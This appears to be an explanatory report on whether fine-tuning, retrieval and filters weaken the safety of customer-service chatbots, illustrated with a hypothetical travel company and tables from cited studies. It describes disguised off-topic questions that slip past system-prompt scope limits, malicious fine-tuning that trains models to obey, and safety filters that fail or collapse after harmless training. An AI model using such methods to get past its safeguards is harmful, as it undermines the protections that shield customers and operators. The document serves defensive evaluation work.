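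This study extends the claim from refusal to clinical judgment. If the results hold up, training on harmless data can also make a model more willing to believe a user over the evidence. Merrow would face the same problem if a customer insisted that she had bought a flexible ticket when the booking record showed otherwise. Tests on tidy questions may not reveal this problem. When Shen and colleagues asked the models to extract the important facts from clean notes, all seven found between 92.5 and 95 per cent of them.

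The loss can also be small. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) used LoRA to train three very small models for healthcare, law and finance, and gave them 200 harmful requests. One, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before the training, so its refusal rate could not fall. The other two failed to refuse these shares of the requests:

| Model | Before | After healthcare | After law | After finance |
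|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

Paramkusham also repeated the training on versions of the data with misleading statements added. Across both sets of runs, the share rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but by only 3.3 percentage points on average, far less than Qi and colleagues found. The effect on truthfulness was mixed. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemma lost 6 to 7 points after training for healthcare and finance, while Llama gained about 2 after training for law and finance.

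The paper also shows how easily such measurements go wrong. Its first version wrongly reported that legal training had destroyed most of Llama's refusals. The program that searched for refusals recognised only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals in which the model wrote "can't" with a curly one. This made the figure for legal training more than six times too high. Even the corrected method counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, including rambling, off-topic replies that help nobody.

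The measured effect on safety also depends on which harmful requests are used. Chhabra and colleagues tested five published models that others had fine-tuned from Llama-2-Chat or Gemma 2 for medicine, law or finance. Four complied with at most one of 100 plain harmful requests, and the fifth, a finance version of Gemma 2, complied with 21. Compliance rates were much higher when the researchers used harmful requests from each model's own field.

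| Model | General harmful requests | Harmful requests in its own field |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, medicine | 0% | 29% |
| Llama-2-Chat, law | 0% | 17% |
| Llama-2-Chat, finance | 0% | 8% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% | 20% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% | 72% |

Chhabra and colleagues give no scores for the original models, so these figures can't show that fine-tuning caused the weakness. The originals may have been just as likely to help with a harmful financial request. The table does show that a clean result on general requests is weak evidence of how a bot will handle harmful requests that resemble its daily work. Merrow's bot, for example, might refuse every request for malware and still answer the question about the cousin's passport.

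Training a model for a particular field does not always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) reports that half of 14 medical models broke fewer rules than the general models they came from.

### What the rates could mean in a month

Suppose that Merrow's bot handles 100,000 chats a month, and that one chat in 1,000 contains a request for something harmful. Both figures are invented. Suppose also that each of those customers asks once, that no filter steps in, and that the bot complies exactly as often as Llama-2 did before and after training on Alpaca. The expected number of harmful answers a month is then

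$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.003 = 0.3 \quad \text{before fine-tuning}$$

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.161 = 16.1 \quad \text{after fine-tuning}$$

The aligned model would give roughly 4 harmful answers a year, compared with roughly 193 for the tuned model.

Merrow might not notice the change, because sixteen chats in 100,000 is a tiny share. If staff read 500 chats at random each month, they would have about a 1 in 13 chance of finding even one of them. Reading random chats is a sensible way to check whether the bot is polite, but a poor way to find rare harmful answers.

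The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one chat in 10,000 contained a harmful request, the tuned model would give between one and two harmful answers a month, and the aligned model about one every three years. The aligned model's rate of 0.3 per cent is also uncertain, because it comes from a single harmful reply out of 330. A model with a true rate of 1 per cent would give one or none in 330 about one time in six. If the true rate were 1 per cent, then with the original share of harmful requests the aligned model would give one harmful answer a month, and the tuned model would give 16 times as many instead of more than 50 times as many.

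Both rates might also be different with real customers. The test gives equal weight to 11 categories of harmful request, but the requests from Merrow's customers would not be spread evenly across them. If most involved fraud, one of the categories where fine-tuning weakened safety most, 16 a month could be too low. Customers can also try again after a refusal, which would raise the count for both versions of the bot.

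Other differences would probably lower it. Qi and colleagues tested the models with Alpaca's general system prompt. Merrow uses its prompt to instruct the bot to answer only questions about bookings, so the bot might refuse a request for malware as off topic even if it didn't recognise the request as harmful. Filters would stop some of the remaining harmful answers. The calculation is most useful as a template in which Merrow could replace each assumption with a figure from its own logs and tests.

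### Which models and requests the tests cover

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, which researchers can afford to train repeatedly. Llama-2-7b-Chat has 7 billion weights, and Paramkusham's models have between 1 and 2.6 billion. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from 2023, is the only commercial model whose safety was measured both before and after fine-tuning. The results are most relevant to companies that tune small open models to save money. There is less evidence about large, recent models tuned through a provider, and none of these experiments used a company's own customer-service conversations as training data.

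The test requests are also unlike most of what customers write. Qi and colleagues took many of their requests from collections of attacks on language models, and sometimes added phrases such as "Give step-by-step instructions with website links" so that any answer that complied would be plainly harmful. This makes scoring easier, but few customers would write that to a travel company's chatbot. The conversations in the Japanese test are subtler but still planned attacks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real clinical conversations are typically not adversarial. The contradictory patients in the test by Shen and colleagues are more like ordinary customers, but there were only 40 of them.

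The test omits some requests that customers are likely to make. OpenAI's policy at the time also prohibited telling people how to treat a health condition and giving them tailored legal advice without a qualified person's review. Qi and colleagues left both out because they found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 mostly complied with such requests without fine-tuning. The traveller who has run out of insulin is asking for this kind of medical advice, so the 330 instructions can't show whether fine-tuning would make the bot's answer to her worse.

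## The view that safety should rest on the system around the model

People who hold the third view argue that no model is safe enough on its own, with or without fine-tuning, so a company should plan for its chatbot to fail. They think companies should treat chatbots the way Merrow treats new staff. Merrow wouldn't let a new agent approve a £5,000 refund in her first week, however well she had done in training. The request would go to a manager. Even good staff make mistakes, so Merrow arranges the work so that one mistake does little damage.

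Merrow would start with a strong aligned model and leave its weights unchanged. It would add clear instructions, retrieved documents, filters, limits on what the bot can promise or do, and handover to staff. For example, a customer might ask for "your 90-day refund", which doesn't exist. The instructions forbid the bot to promise refunds, and the retrieved documents give it the real rule. If the bot promises one anyway, a filter for promises of money may block the reply. If the filter misses it, the bot still can't access the payment system, so no money moves until a staff member looks at the booking.

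Merrow may still want fine-tuning for tone or speed, but no longer depends on it for safety. The other parts of the system are also easier to fix, since Merrow can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, while changing the model's learned behavior takes another round of training.

Even people who build one of these parts tend to recommend having the others. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a gate that rejects out-of-scope questions, and recommends combining it with policy filters and, where the stakes are high, human review. The protection the whole system gives depends on how often each part fails and whether the parts fail together.

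### How far instructions alone go

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of instructions alone. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 bots with one job each, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt set out the bot's role, what it should and shouldn't answer, and what to say when declining. Every bot received 50 questions within its job and 3,351 outside it, all in English. The out-of-scope questions came from a standard collection of exam questions on subjects such as astronomy and law. The researchers asked them directly, then again disguised as part of the bot's job.

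The score combines two percentages. A is the share of proper questions that the bot accepts, and R is the share of out-of-scope questions that it refuses, averaged over the direct and disguised versions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times A \times R}{A + R}, \qquad R = \frac{R_{\text{direct}} + R_{\text{disguised}}}{2}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A bot that answered everything would score zero, and so would one that refused everything. Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62 per cent of the proper questions. It refused 69.73 per cent of the direct out-of-scope questions and 4.21 per cent of the disguised ones, so R is 36.97 and the score is

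$$\frac{2 \times 99.62 \times 36.97}{99.62 + 36.97} = 53.93$$

An ordinary average would have given 68. Even 54 may make the model's behaviour sound better than it was, since the model answered about 96 of every 100 disguised questions.

| Model | Proper questions accepted | Direct out-of-scope questions refused | Disguised ones refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.45 |
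| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.05 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.93 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.84 |

The best models did very well with only a system prompt. For companies that can afford a top model, this weakens the argument that a bot needs fine-tuning to stay on topic. The cheaper models from the same developers did much worse, so Merrow couldn't rely on tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro if it launched with Flash-Lite to save money.

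The out-of-scope questions were harmless, and a travel bot does no harm by explaining a point of astronomy. Lei and colleagues argue that such a bot has lost control, and that this may be a sign of weaker protection against serious failures. The second claim seems doubtful, because staying on topic and refusing harmful requests are separate skills. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of the model at the bottom of the table, gave unsafe answers to only 0.3 per cent of 5,592 harmful questions when it was given no documents.

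The wording of the system prompt makes a large difference to how well a model stays within its scope. Llama-3.3 refused 18 per cent of direct out-of-scope questions when given only the first paragraph of its instructions, and 71 per cent when given all eight. It accepted at least 96 per cent of proper questions however much of the prompt it was given. With the longer prompt, however, another model, Mistral 24B, accepted fewer proper questions, down from 91 to 72 per cent.

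Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each customer message, telling the model to return to the system prompt before answering. Llama-3.3's score rose by 41 points to 94.99, and it still accepted 98 per cent of proper questions. But the same reminder cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of proper questions from 97 to 57 per cent, and Gemma-3 27B's from 74 to 37 per cent. Merrow would have to test the reminder on its own model, because it can make a bot that answers too much refuse about half of proper questions.

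All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and the project page for declare-lab's *OffTopicEval* lists no newer closed models. Tests published in 2026 of whether models follow company rules suggest that strong models now rarely break the rules directly and that other problems are now the main difficulty.

### When several rules apply at once

*COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,920 questions about the rules of organisations in eight industries. The models handled more than 95 per cent of legitimate requests correctly, but refused only 13 to 40 per cent of requests designed to get round a prohibition.

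Ordinary customers can cause trouble for a chatbot without trying to get around its rules. For example, a woman asks Merrow's bot to move her flight and her sister's, and to tell her when her sister will now land. Under Merrow's rules, the bot can discuss changes only after an identity check, and it can't reveal another traveller's details. To reply correctly, it has to do some of what she asks, delay some of it and decline the rest.

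Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, built 900 questions of this kind for 30 invented companies and gave each model the company's full rules in its system prompt. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 15.89 per cent of them wrong. The figure was 18.33 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 49.33 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, the worst of nine models. The researchers also split the questions into parts that each involved one rule, and the five models they tested on these parts got only 2.4 to 4.2 per cent wrong.

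Rules that require a check before an answer were the hardest for seven of the nine models. A common mistake was to give the information before the customer had met the condition. Not all errors were unsafe, because an error could also be a failure to provide something the customer was entitled to.

These rates don't predict how often a live bot would fail, because the researchers chose questions likely to cause errors. When they had a model write questions from the companies' rules, without that selection, the error rate in a trial with two models was about 4 per cent instead of 32. But the automatic judge missed 30 per cent of the errors that people found in a sample and seldom marked a good reply as bad, so the true rates on the 900 questions are probably higher than the published ones.

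The problem also occurs outside invented companies. Of 1,000 real exchanges with deployed chatbots, nearly half involved more than one rule, and those went wrong about three times as often as the rest. The team also put 30 of its difficult questions to each of three American city chatbots (Tampa, Denver and Seabrook) and judged 44 of the 90 replies incorrect.

Clear instructions to a strong model are a good first layer of protection for a bot with a few simple rules, but a weaker one for a company like Merrow, whose rules on fares, identity and privacy constantly overlap.

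### What retrieval fixes

Instructions can't make a chatbot give the right cancellation rule if it doesn't know the rule. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested five small open models on 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered 4 to 10 per cent correctly from memory, and 82 to 92 per cent correctly when given a document that contained the answer.

When the researchers mixed in distracting passages, accuracy fell to between 20 and 33 per cent. Larger models would probably do better, but the drop shows how much accuracy depends on what the search returns. If a customer asks about an economy fare and the search also returns the business-class rules and last year's price list, the bot may quote the wrong document, even though it is a genuine Merrow one.

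An and colleagues found that retrieval increased harmful answers from most models, although one might expect a bot working from the company's own harmless pages to give fewer. They gave 11 models their harmful questions again, this time with five paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those. Eight gave far more unsafe answers than before. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

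Harmful documents explain little of the rise. Only 5.3 per cent of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9 per cent of the time when the paragraphs were safe. Sometimes the model used harmless material harmfully, for instance by turning a text on countering climate change denial into a misleading speech. In other cases it did not follow the instruction and added information from its training. An and colleagues suspect that the model treats the request as an ordinary reading task because summarising documents is too unlike the situations in its safety training.

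A company may not keep a model safe simply by not fine-tuning it, because retrieval seems capable of similar damage. In tests of retrieval, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of questions without retrieved documents and 7.8 per cent with safe documents, although its weights were unchanged. Qi and colleagues measured a rate of 16.1 per cent after fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, gave unsafe answers to only 0.7 per cent of questions with safe documents.

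In the newer study, Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the possible causes by asking their five models 346 harmful questions in four ways: with no documents, with a document containing the harmful answer, with documents on the same subject that lacked the answer, and with unrelated documents. All five models gave the most harmful replies when a document contained the answer. Documents on the same subject made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly less safe and one other model slightly less safe, while the other three gave harmful replies at roughly the same rate as with no documents, or a lower one. Unrelated documents produced the fewest harmful replies, so prompt length alone isn't the cause.

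Part of that last result is less reassuring than it looks. Models with unrelated documents often declined only because the documents didn't cover the question, and those refusals disappear once someone adds the missing document. If Merrow loads its staff manual on spotting forged passports into the bot's search system, the customer who wants to travel as his cousin may get a useful summary. It would be safer to give the customer bot only documents that customers could read anyway.

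### How filters work and where they fail

Most filters for harmful content are language models, usually smaller than the chatbot, that label each message or draft reply safe or unsafe. Some produce a probability for each kind of harm, and the company chooses the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

Three widely used filters are Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran all three on the replies in their study and found that the filters often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, LlamaGuard and WildGuard scored 0.66 with each other, and each scored just under 0.5 with ShieldGemma.

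Overall, the filters flagged similar shares of the replies, from 14 to 20 per cent, but they caught different things. On questions about fraud and scams, WildGuard flagged 16.2 per cent of replies, LlamaGuard 14.8 per cent and ShieldGemma 0.2 per cent. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and fraud falls mostly outside those categories. On assault, LlamaGuard flagged 8 per cent, while the other two flagged 23 and 26 per cent. A travel company that chose ShieldGemma for its good overall score could have almost no protection against requests about fraud and scams, the kind of harmful request it is most likely to get.

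None of the three is designed to catch an invented refund, because "You have 90 days to claim your money back" looks polite and harmless unless you know Merrow's rules. Merrow needs its own check for that, such as a second model that compares each draft with the retrieved policy, though that model can misread the policy too.

Filters can also stop catching harmful requests after fine-tuning. Merrow might want to train one to stop blocking questions about kitchen knives in hold luggage. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues trained three filters on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca and reported the results in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. One of these filters, IBM's Granite Guardian, refused 17 of 20 harmful requests before the training. Afterwards it refused none, and all its outputs were unclear, neither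 a refusal nor an answer.

The researchers tested WildGuard more thoroughly, on four standard sets of attacks. The share of successful attacks rose from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent after the harmless training. They then added a training penalty for changing the parts of the filter's internal activity that separate harmful from harmless requests. With the penalty, WildGuard's rate fell to 3.6 per cent, below the original 9.2, and Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 requests again.

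Granite Guardian's collapse is striking, but the test used only 20 requests and its scoring is questionable. Hossain and colleagues looked for words that signal a refusal, whereas a filter is meant to classify text as safe or unsafe. By their measure, LlamaGuard refused only 5 per cent of harmful requests before any training and 15 per cent afterwards. These low figures reflect the measure more than LlamaGuard's ability. Alpaca is an odd choice of training data for a filter, since a company would more likely use examples labelled safe or unsafe. The WildGuard result is firmer, and is reason enough for Merrow to retest any filter it has trained.

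Merrow should also decide what happens when a filter's output makes no sense. If its software blocks a message only when the filter returns "unsafe", a broken filter lets everything through without anyone noticing. Requiring "safe" before a message can pass means the same fault stops every conversation, so Merrow will find out within minutes.

### Limits and handover

A limit in ordinary software doesn't depend on a model's judgment, as instructions and filters do. If the booking system rejects any refund above £50 without a staff login, no phrasing of the request will get the bot to pay out more. Similarly, the system can release only the records of the customer who has logged in.

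It is easier to limit what a chatbot does than what it says. But customers can rely on what it says too, and Air Canada had to honour something its chatbot had told a passenger. For statements about money, Merrow could have the bot show the exact paragraph from its policy page instead of describing it. The replies would be stiffer, but the bot would have fewer chances to misstate the policy.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that systems in regulated fields refuse or redirect out-of-scope requests, and that companies test for this directly. In its example, an assistant meant to explain the software settings of a clinical research platform is asked about treatment, and even a correct answer could breach the field's rules.

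Redirection works less well when the chatbot has to notice the need for it. In tests by Liu, Hu and colleagues, some questions required the chatbot to stop and send the customer to another channel. GPT-5.5 got 22 per cent of these wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro 17 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 53 per cent. Merrow could instead use a simple rule that sends every message mentioning insulin to a person. The rule would also redirect customers who only want to know whether they can take insulin on board, which seems acceptable. It would not help customers who write at night if nobody was there to answer.

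### Shared weaknesses and added costs

Critics object that several layers may fail on the same requests. The chance that a harmful answer reaches the customer is

$$P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{filter misses it} \mid \text{model complies})$$

The second term is the filter's miss rate on replies to the harmful requests the model complies with, which may be much higher than its overall miss rate. If a model complies with 10 of 100 harmful requests and the filter misses half of those replies, then 5 get through. An estimate based on an overall miss rate of a fifth would be only 2.

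There is reason to expect some overlap, because LlamaGuard-3 is built on Llama 3.1 and WildGuard on a Mistral model. A company that guards a Llama chatbot with LlamaGuard therefore has two layers with much the same pretraining. None of these studies measured how much this shared pretraining matters. The disagreements between filters suggest that a second filter from another developer would catch some of what the first missed.

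One failure can also make others more likely. Lei and colleagues tested a bot for staff questions, built on Llama-3.3, that normally refused 99.6 per cent of direct out-of-scope questions. After it had answered one disguised out-of-scope question, it refused only 53 per cent of the direct ones that followed. Two of the five models in this experiment hardly changed on direct questions, but all five got worse at refusing disguised ones. A filter that checks each reply without the earlier conversation is not exposed to the earlier mistake. It can also recognise an off-topic answer, such as one about chemistry, however the question was disguised. Safety layers that examine different things are less likely to fail together than several that all read the customer's message.

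Wrongful refusals are harder to avoid, because nearly all customers are innocent. Take Merrow's 100,000 chats a month, of which 100 contain a harmful request. A filter that catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly stops 2 per cent of the rest will stop 80 harmful chats and 1,998 harmless ones. With three such layers making independent mistakes, the share of harmless chats stopped rises to

$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

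or nearly 5,900 a month. They may also fall unevenly, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* warns that a scope gate could reject some groups of users or some topics more often than others. Merrow can soften the damage by sending doubtful chats to staff instead of refusing them, but then it has to pay people to read thousands of questions about kitchen knives.

Each filter that uses a language model also costs money to run and takes time. A filter on replies can't start until at least part of the draft is written, which delays the answer to the customer. Merrow could run the slower checks only on replies that mention money, health or identity documents, and skip them when the bot is telling a customer where a parcel is.

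The choice of model still matters even with a good set of layers. A filter would have to stop about 98 of every 100 harmful replies from the tuned Llama-2 to bring its harmfulness rate back to what it was before the Alpaca training. The same filter would also make the original model safer, so Merrow would still be worse off with the tuned model unless the training prevented enough other mistakes to compensate.

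## Whether the loss of safety is general or depends on the model, the data and the test

Merrow can put filters and limits around either a tuned or an untuned bot, but it still has to choose between them. If fine-tuning always weakened refusals, Merrow would need a strong reason to tune at all. If the damage came only from careless training, Merrow could avoid it by training carefully. If faulty tests had exaggerated the damage, tuning would be less risky than those tests suggested. Some evidence supports each possibility.

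### One hundred models, many verdicts

*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026), the widest survey so far, analysed the safety of 100 models using both general safety tests and tests for particular fields. Some were widely used medical and legal models, and others were open models and versions of them tuned under controlled conditions. Training on harmless data often changed the results a lot, but in no consistent direction. Models frequently improved on some tests and got worse on others.

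This is a problem for a company that relies on the developer's tests of the original model, because Khan and colleagues found nothing that would let it calculate a tuned model's score from the original's. If tuning always doubled the number of harmful answers, for example, Merrow could double the developer's figure and decide whether the result was acceptable. Without such a rule, Merrow can't infer from the original model's good score how the version its customers will use would score, and even one good score for that version is little guide to its result on the next test.

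Regulators have a similar difficulty. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that rules for the original developer can become ineffective once another company changes the model. Governments could regulate the companies that do the tuning, but there are many of them, they vary widely, and the rules might stifle them. Governments could also require the original developers to restrict what customers can change.

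Smaller studies also give mixed results. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) covers four combinations of training task and unrelated behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning made the unrelated behaviour worse in three and better in the fourth. In one case, training on programming examples increased a model's stereotyping, which a company would be unlikely to check for after that kind of training.

### The same training on four models

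A survey of existing models can't easily separate the effect of the model from that of the data. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four aligned models on the same five harmless datasets. One was Alpaca, and the other four had answers that a program could check: school maths problems (GSM8K), harder science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and multiple-choice school science (ARC). They used LoRA with four combinations of settings and trained for five epochs each time.

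They wanted checkable answers so they could identify the version of each model that did its task best, which is the one a company would normally keep. The safety of a badly trained version that nobody would launch matters much less. After training, they gave the models 1,840 harmful questions from existing collections and used LlamaGuard to classify the replies. The table shows the share of replies marked as harmful for the most accurate version of each model.

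| Model | Before | After maths | After science reasoning | After yes-or-no | After multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 17.1% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 35.8% |

The smallest model became less safe after training on every task. The two 8B models stayed within three percentage points of their starting rates, except for Qwen3-8B after multiple choice, and Qwen3-4B improved greatly on three of the four tasks. Qwen3-4B was also by far the least safe model before fine-tuning, so it had the most room to improve. A company that trained a model like that on maths could truthfully report that the training had made it safer, but its chatbot would still be less safe than an untuned Llama-3.1-8B.

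The choice of harmful questions could also determine whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model more or less harmful. The 1,840 questions came in four sets. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B had a much lower harmfulness rate than the original model on one set, SORRY-Bench, but a higher rate on another, which contained 500 plainly malicious requests from a collection called BeaverTails.

### When a judge mistakes nonsense for harm

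On the multiple-choice questions, harmful answers rose from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent in Qwen3-8B, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies and found that many were meaningless.

The multiple-choice data trained the models to answer with a single letter, and some versions did so whatever the question was. When asked how to launder money, such a model may reply "C". Replies like this give no help with the crime, but LlamaGuard labelled many of them unsafe, probably because its training data contained nothing like a dangerous question followed by one letter. The researchers describe this as a lack of capability mistaken for a lack of safety. The yes-or-no data also produced many incoherent replies, so the figures in that column need some caution as well.

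A simple formula shows how much a judge's mistakes can matter. If *h* is the true share of harmful replies, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{measured rate} = h \times s + (1 - h) \times f$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of the original model's replies are harmful, and that the judge flags 90 per cent of harmful replies and 2 per cent of harmless ones. The measured rate of harm is then 2.9 per cent. If tuning leaves the true rate at 1 per cent but makes the replies so odd that the judge flags 8 per cent of the harmless ones, the measured rate roughly triples, to 8.8 per cent.

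To detect the problem, Vishnubhotla and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the replies' perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. Gibberish usually has a high perplexity, and on the whole the versions of Qwen3-4B with higher-perplexity replies had higher harmfulness rates. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity with every safety score. Merrow could get much of the same benefit by reading 50 of the replies.

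A support bot that writes full sentences is less likely to cause this error. But companies also train models to sort messages into categories such as "refund" or "baggage", and such a model could well answer a harmful question with "baggage". For models with such restricted outputs, the researchers suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format of the model's task.

Judges can disagree even about coherent replies because they measure different things. For the models trained on Alpaca, the researchers compared LlamaGuard's verdicts with those of a second judge, which records whether a model complied with a request. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, so some replies answered the question without being harmful. For example, a bot asked how people forge visas might explain in general terms how border officers detect forgeries. In the smallest model, the two measures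 often moved in opposite directions over the five epochs of training, so whether the model appeared to become safer could depend on which measure was used.

### Chance, temperature and the length of training

Researchers usually train a model once and test it once, since each run costs money. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a result depends on chance. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, ran each combination five times, and saved the model after each of five epochs. A further experiment on the models' training data, described below, brought the total to 150 versions.

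The five runs differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Each version then received the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench. The largest difference was for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, which complied with 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another, a gap of about 40 requests.

Test results also depend partly on chance. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero it always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings its replies vary. Raising the temperature from zero to 0.7 increased Llama's average harmfulness score but had no clear effect on Mistral's. Repeated tests of the same model at 0.7 gave different results, and the tuned models generally varied more than the originals. So a company that tests its bot once at zero and then launches it at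 0.7 hasn't tested it at the setting its customers will use.

Harmfulness still rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, whatever the seed. Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to files whose names Meta and Mistral use for the pretrained versions. If they trained those files, part of the rise may come from the models learning to answer questions at all, rather than forgetting to refuse.

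Studies disagree about how the length of training affects safety. In the tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, models generally became less safe during the first and second epochs and then recovered, while their accuracy kept improving. If this is typical, experiments that stop after one epoch test models when they are near their least safe. Qi and colleagues stopped after one epoch in their main experiment on Alpaca and Dolly, and so did Hawkins and colleagues. But Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness either kept rising or stayed high through all five epochs, so Merrow can't rely on extra training to restore safety.

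Careless training can therefore explain only part of the loss of safety. Qi and colleagues found a marked loss even with Meta's recommended settings. Choosing the most accurate version, as a careful company would, kept the two 8B models close to their original level of safety on most tasks, but it didn't protect the 1B model.

### How far the training data decide

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) argued in *Do as I Do (Safely)* that the earlier warnings were based on general instruction data such as Alpaca and Dolly, whereas many users train models on tasks with definite right answers. They tuned Llama-2 7B on seven datasets of such tasks, including maths, true-or-false questions and sentence completion. They concluded that well-meaning users who formatted the data in the usual way were unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident.

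Malicious users could weaken a model's safety on purpose with the same data. They could have a language model rewrite each question as an order and each answer as a full, compliant reply, or they could tell the model being fine-tuned, throughout training, that it was an absolutely obedient agent. Both methods hardly changed the facts in the training file, but they trained the model to obey.

The finding about well-meaning users is only limited reassurance for Merrow. Nobody has rewritten its booking conversations with bad intentions, but in them a customer asks for something in ordinary language and an agent helps, so their form is closer to Alpaca than to a list of true-or-false questions.

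Later studies also disagree about task data. *RefusalGuard* reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used the same model, dataset and training method, and measured a rise from 5.1 to 6.9 per cent. The difference must come from the training settings, the harmful questions or the judge, and any of the three could matter.

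Fraser and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of training itself. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written, and then trained Llama on those. The model was far less harmful than after training on the original answers. After one epoch on its own answers to Dolly, it was even slightly safer than before training, though it later became a little less safe. Most of the loss of safety apparently comes from training the model towards text that it wouldn't have written. The doubt about which version of Llama they used applies here too.

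This creates a difficult choice for Merrow, because the main reason to train on staff conversations is that staff write differently from the model.

### Two results for UltraMedical

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other about the safety of UltraMedical, a family of medical models built on Llama. Nakao and Takemoto found that the models were consistently safer than their general counterparts. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues found that one of them was far less safe.

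Li and colleagues wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions in ten categories, such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. Many sound like questions from a doctor or a forensic scientist. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave answers with some unsafe content to 1.6 per cent of them, and Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical did so for 61.2 per cent. On a stricter measure, which counted only concrete instructions that someone could follow, the rates were 1.5 and 47.5 per cent.

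The two teams probably tested the same model. Nakao and Takemoto describe theirs as UltraMedical models built on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which fits Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, but they don't give the exact versions in their text.

The tests differed a great deal. Nakao and Takemoto had each model control a simulated robot in a hospital room and gave it 270 harmful commands, such as ignoring an alarm or showing a patient's records on the television. The model had to reply with a structured command, and refusals may be weaker in that format than in conversation. All 17 Llama models, which seem to include the medical versions, broke medical ethics in more than 60 per cent of cases. The general Llama models therefore had little safety for fine-tuning to remove in this test, and UltraMedical could do better than they did and still fail most of the time.

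In the test by Li and colleagues, by contrast, the original model refused almost everything, so fine-tuning could reduce its safety a great deal. A single model could easily produce both results. Another possible explanation is that UltraMedical was simply worse at writing valid robot commands, since a garbled plan may harm nobody. The researchers checked whether models refused harmless commands, but a muddled attempt at one wouldn't have counted as a refusal.

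The conversational test is more relevant to a company with a chatbot. On this test, the results of medical training can also differ widely. Another medical version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by a different maker, gave unsafe answers to only 4.8 per cent of the questions. It had the same starting model and field as UltraMedical, so the difference must come from the training data or the training method.

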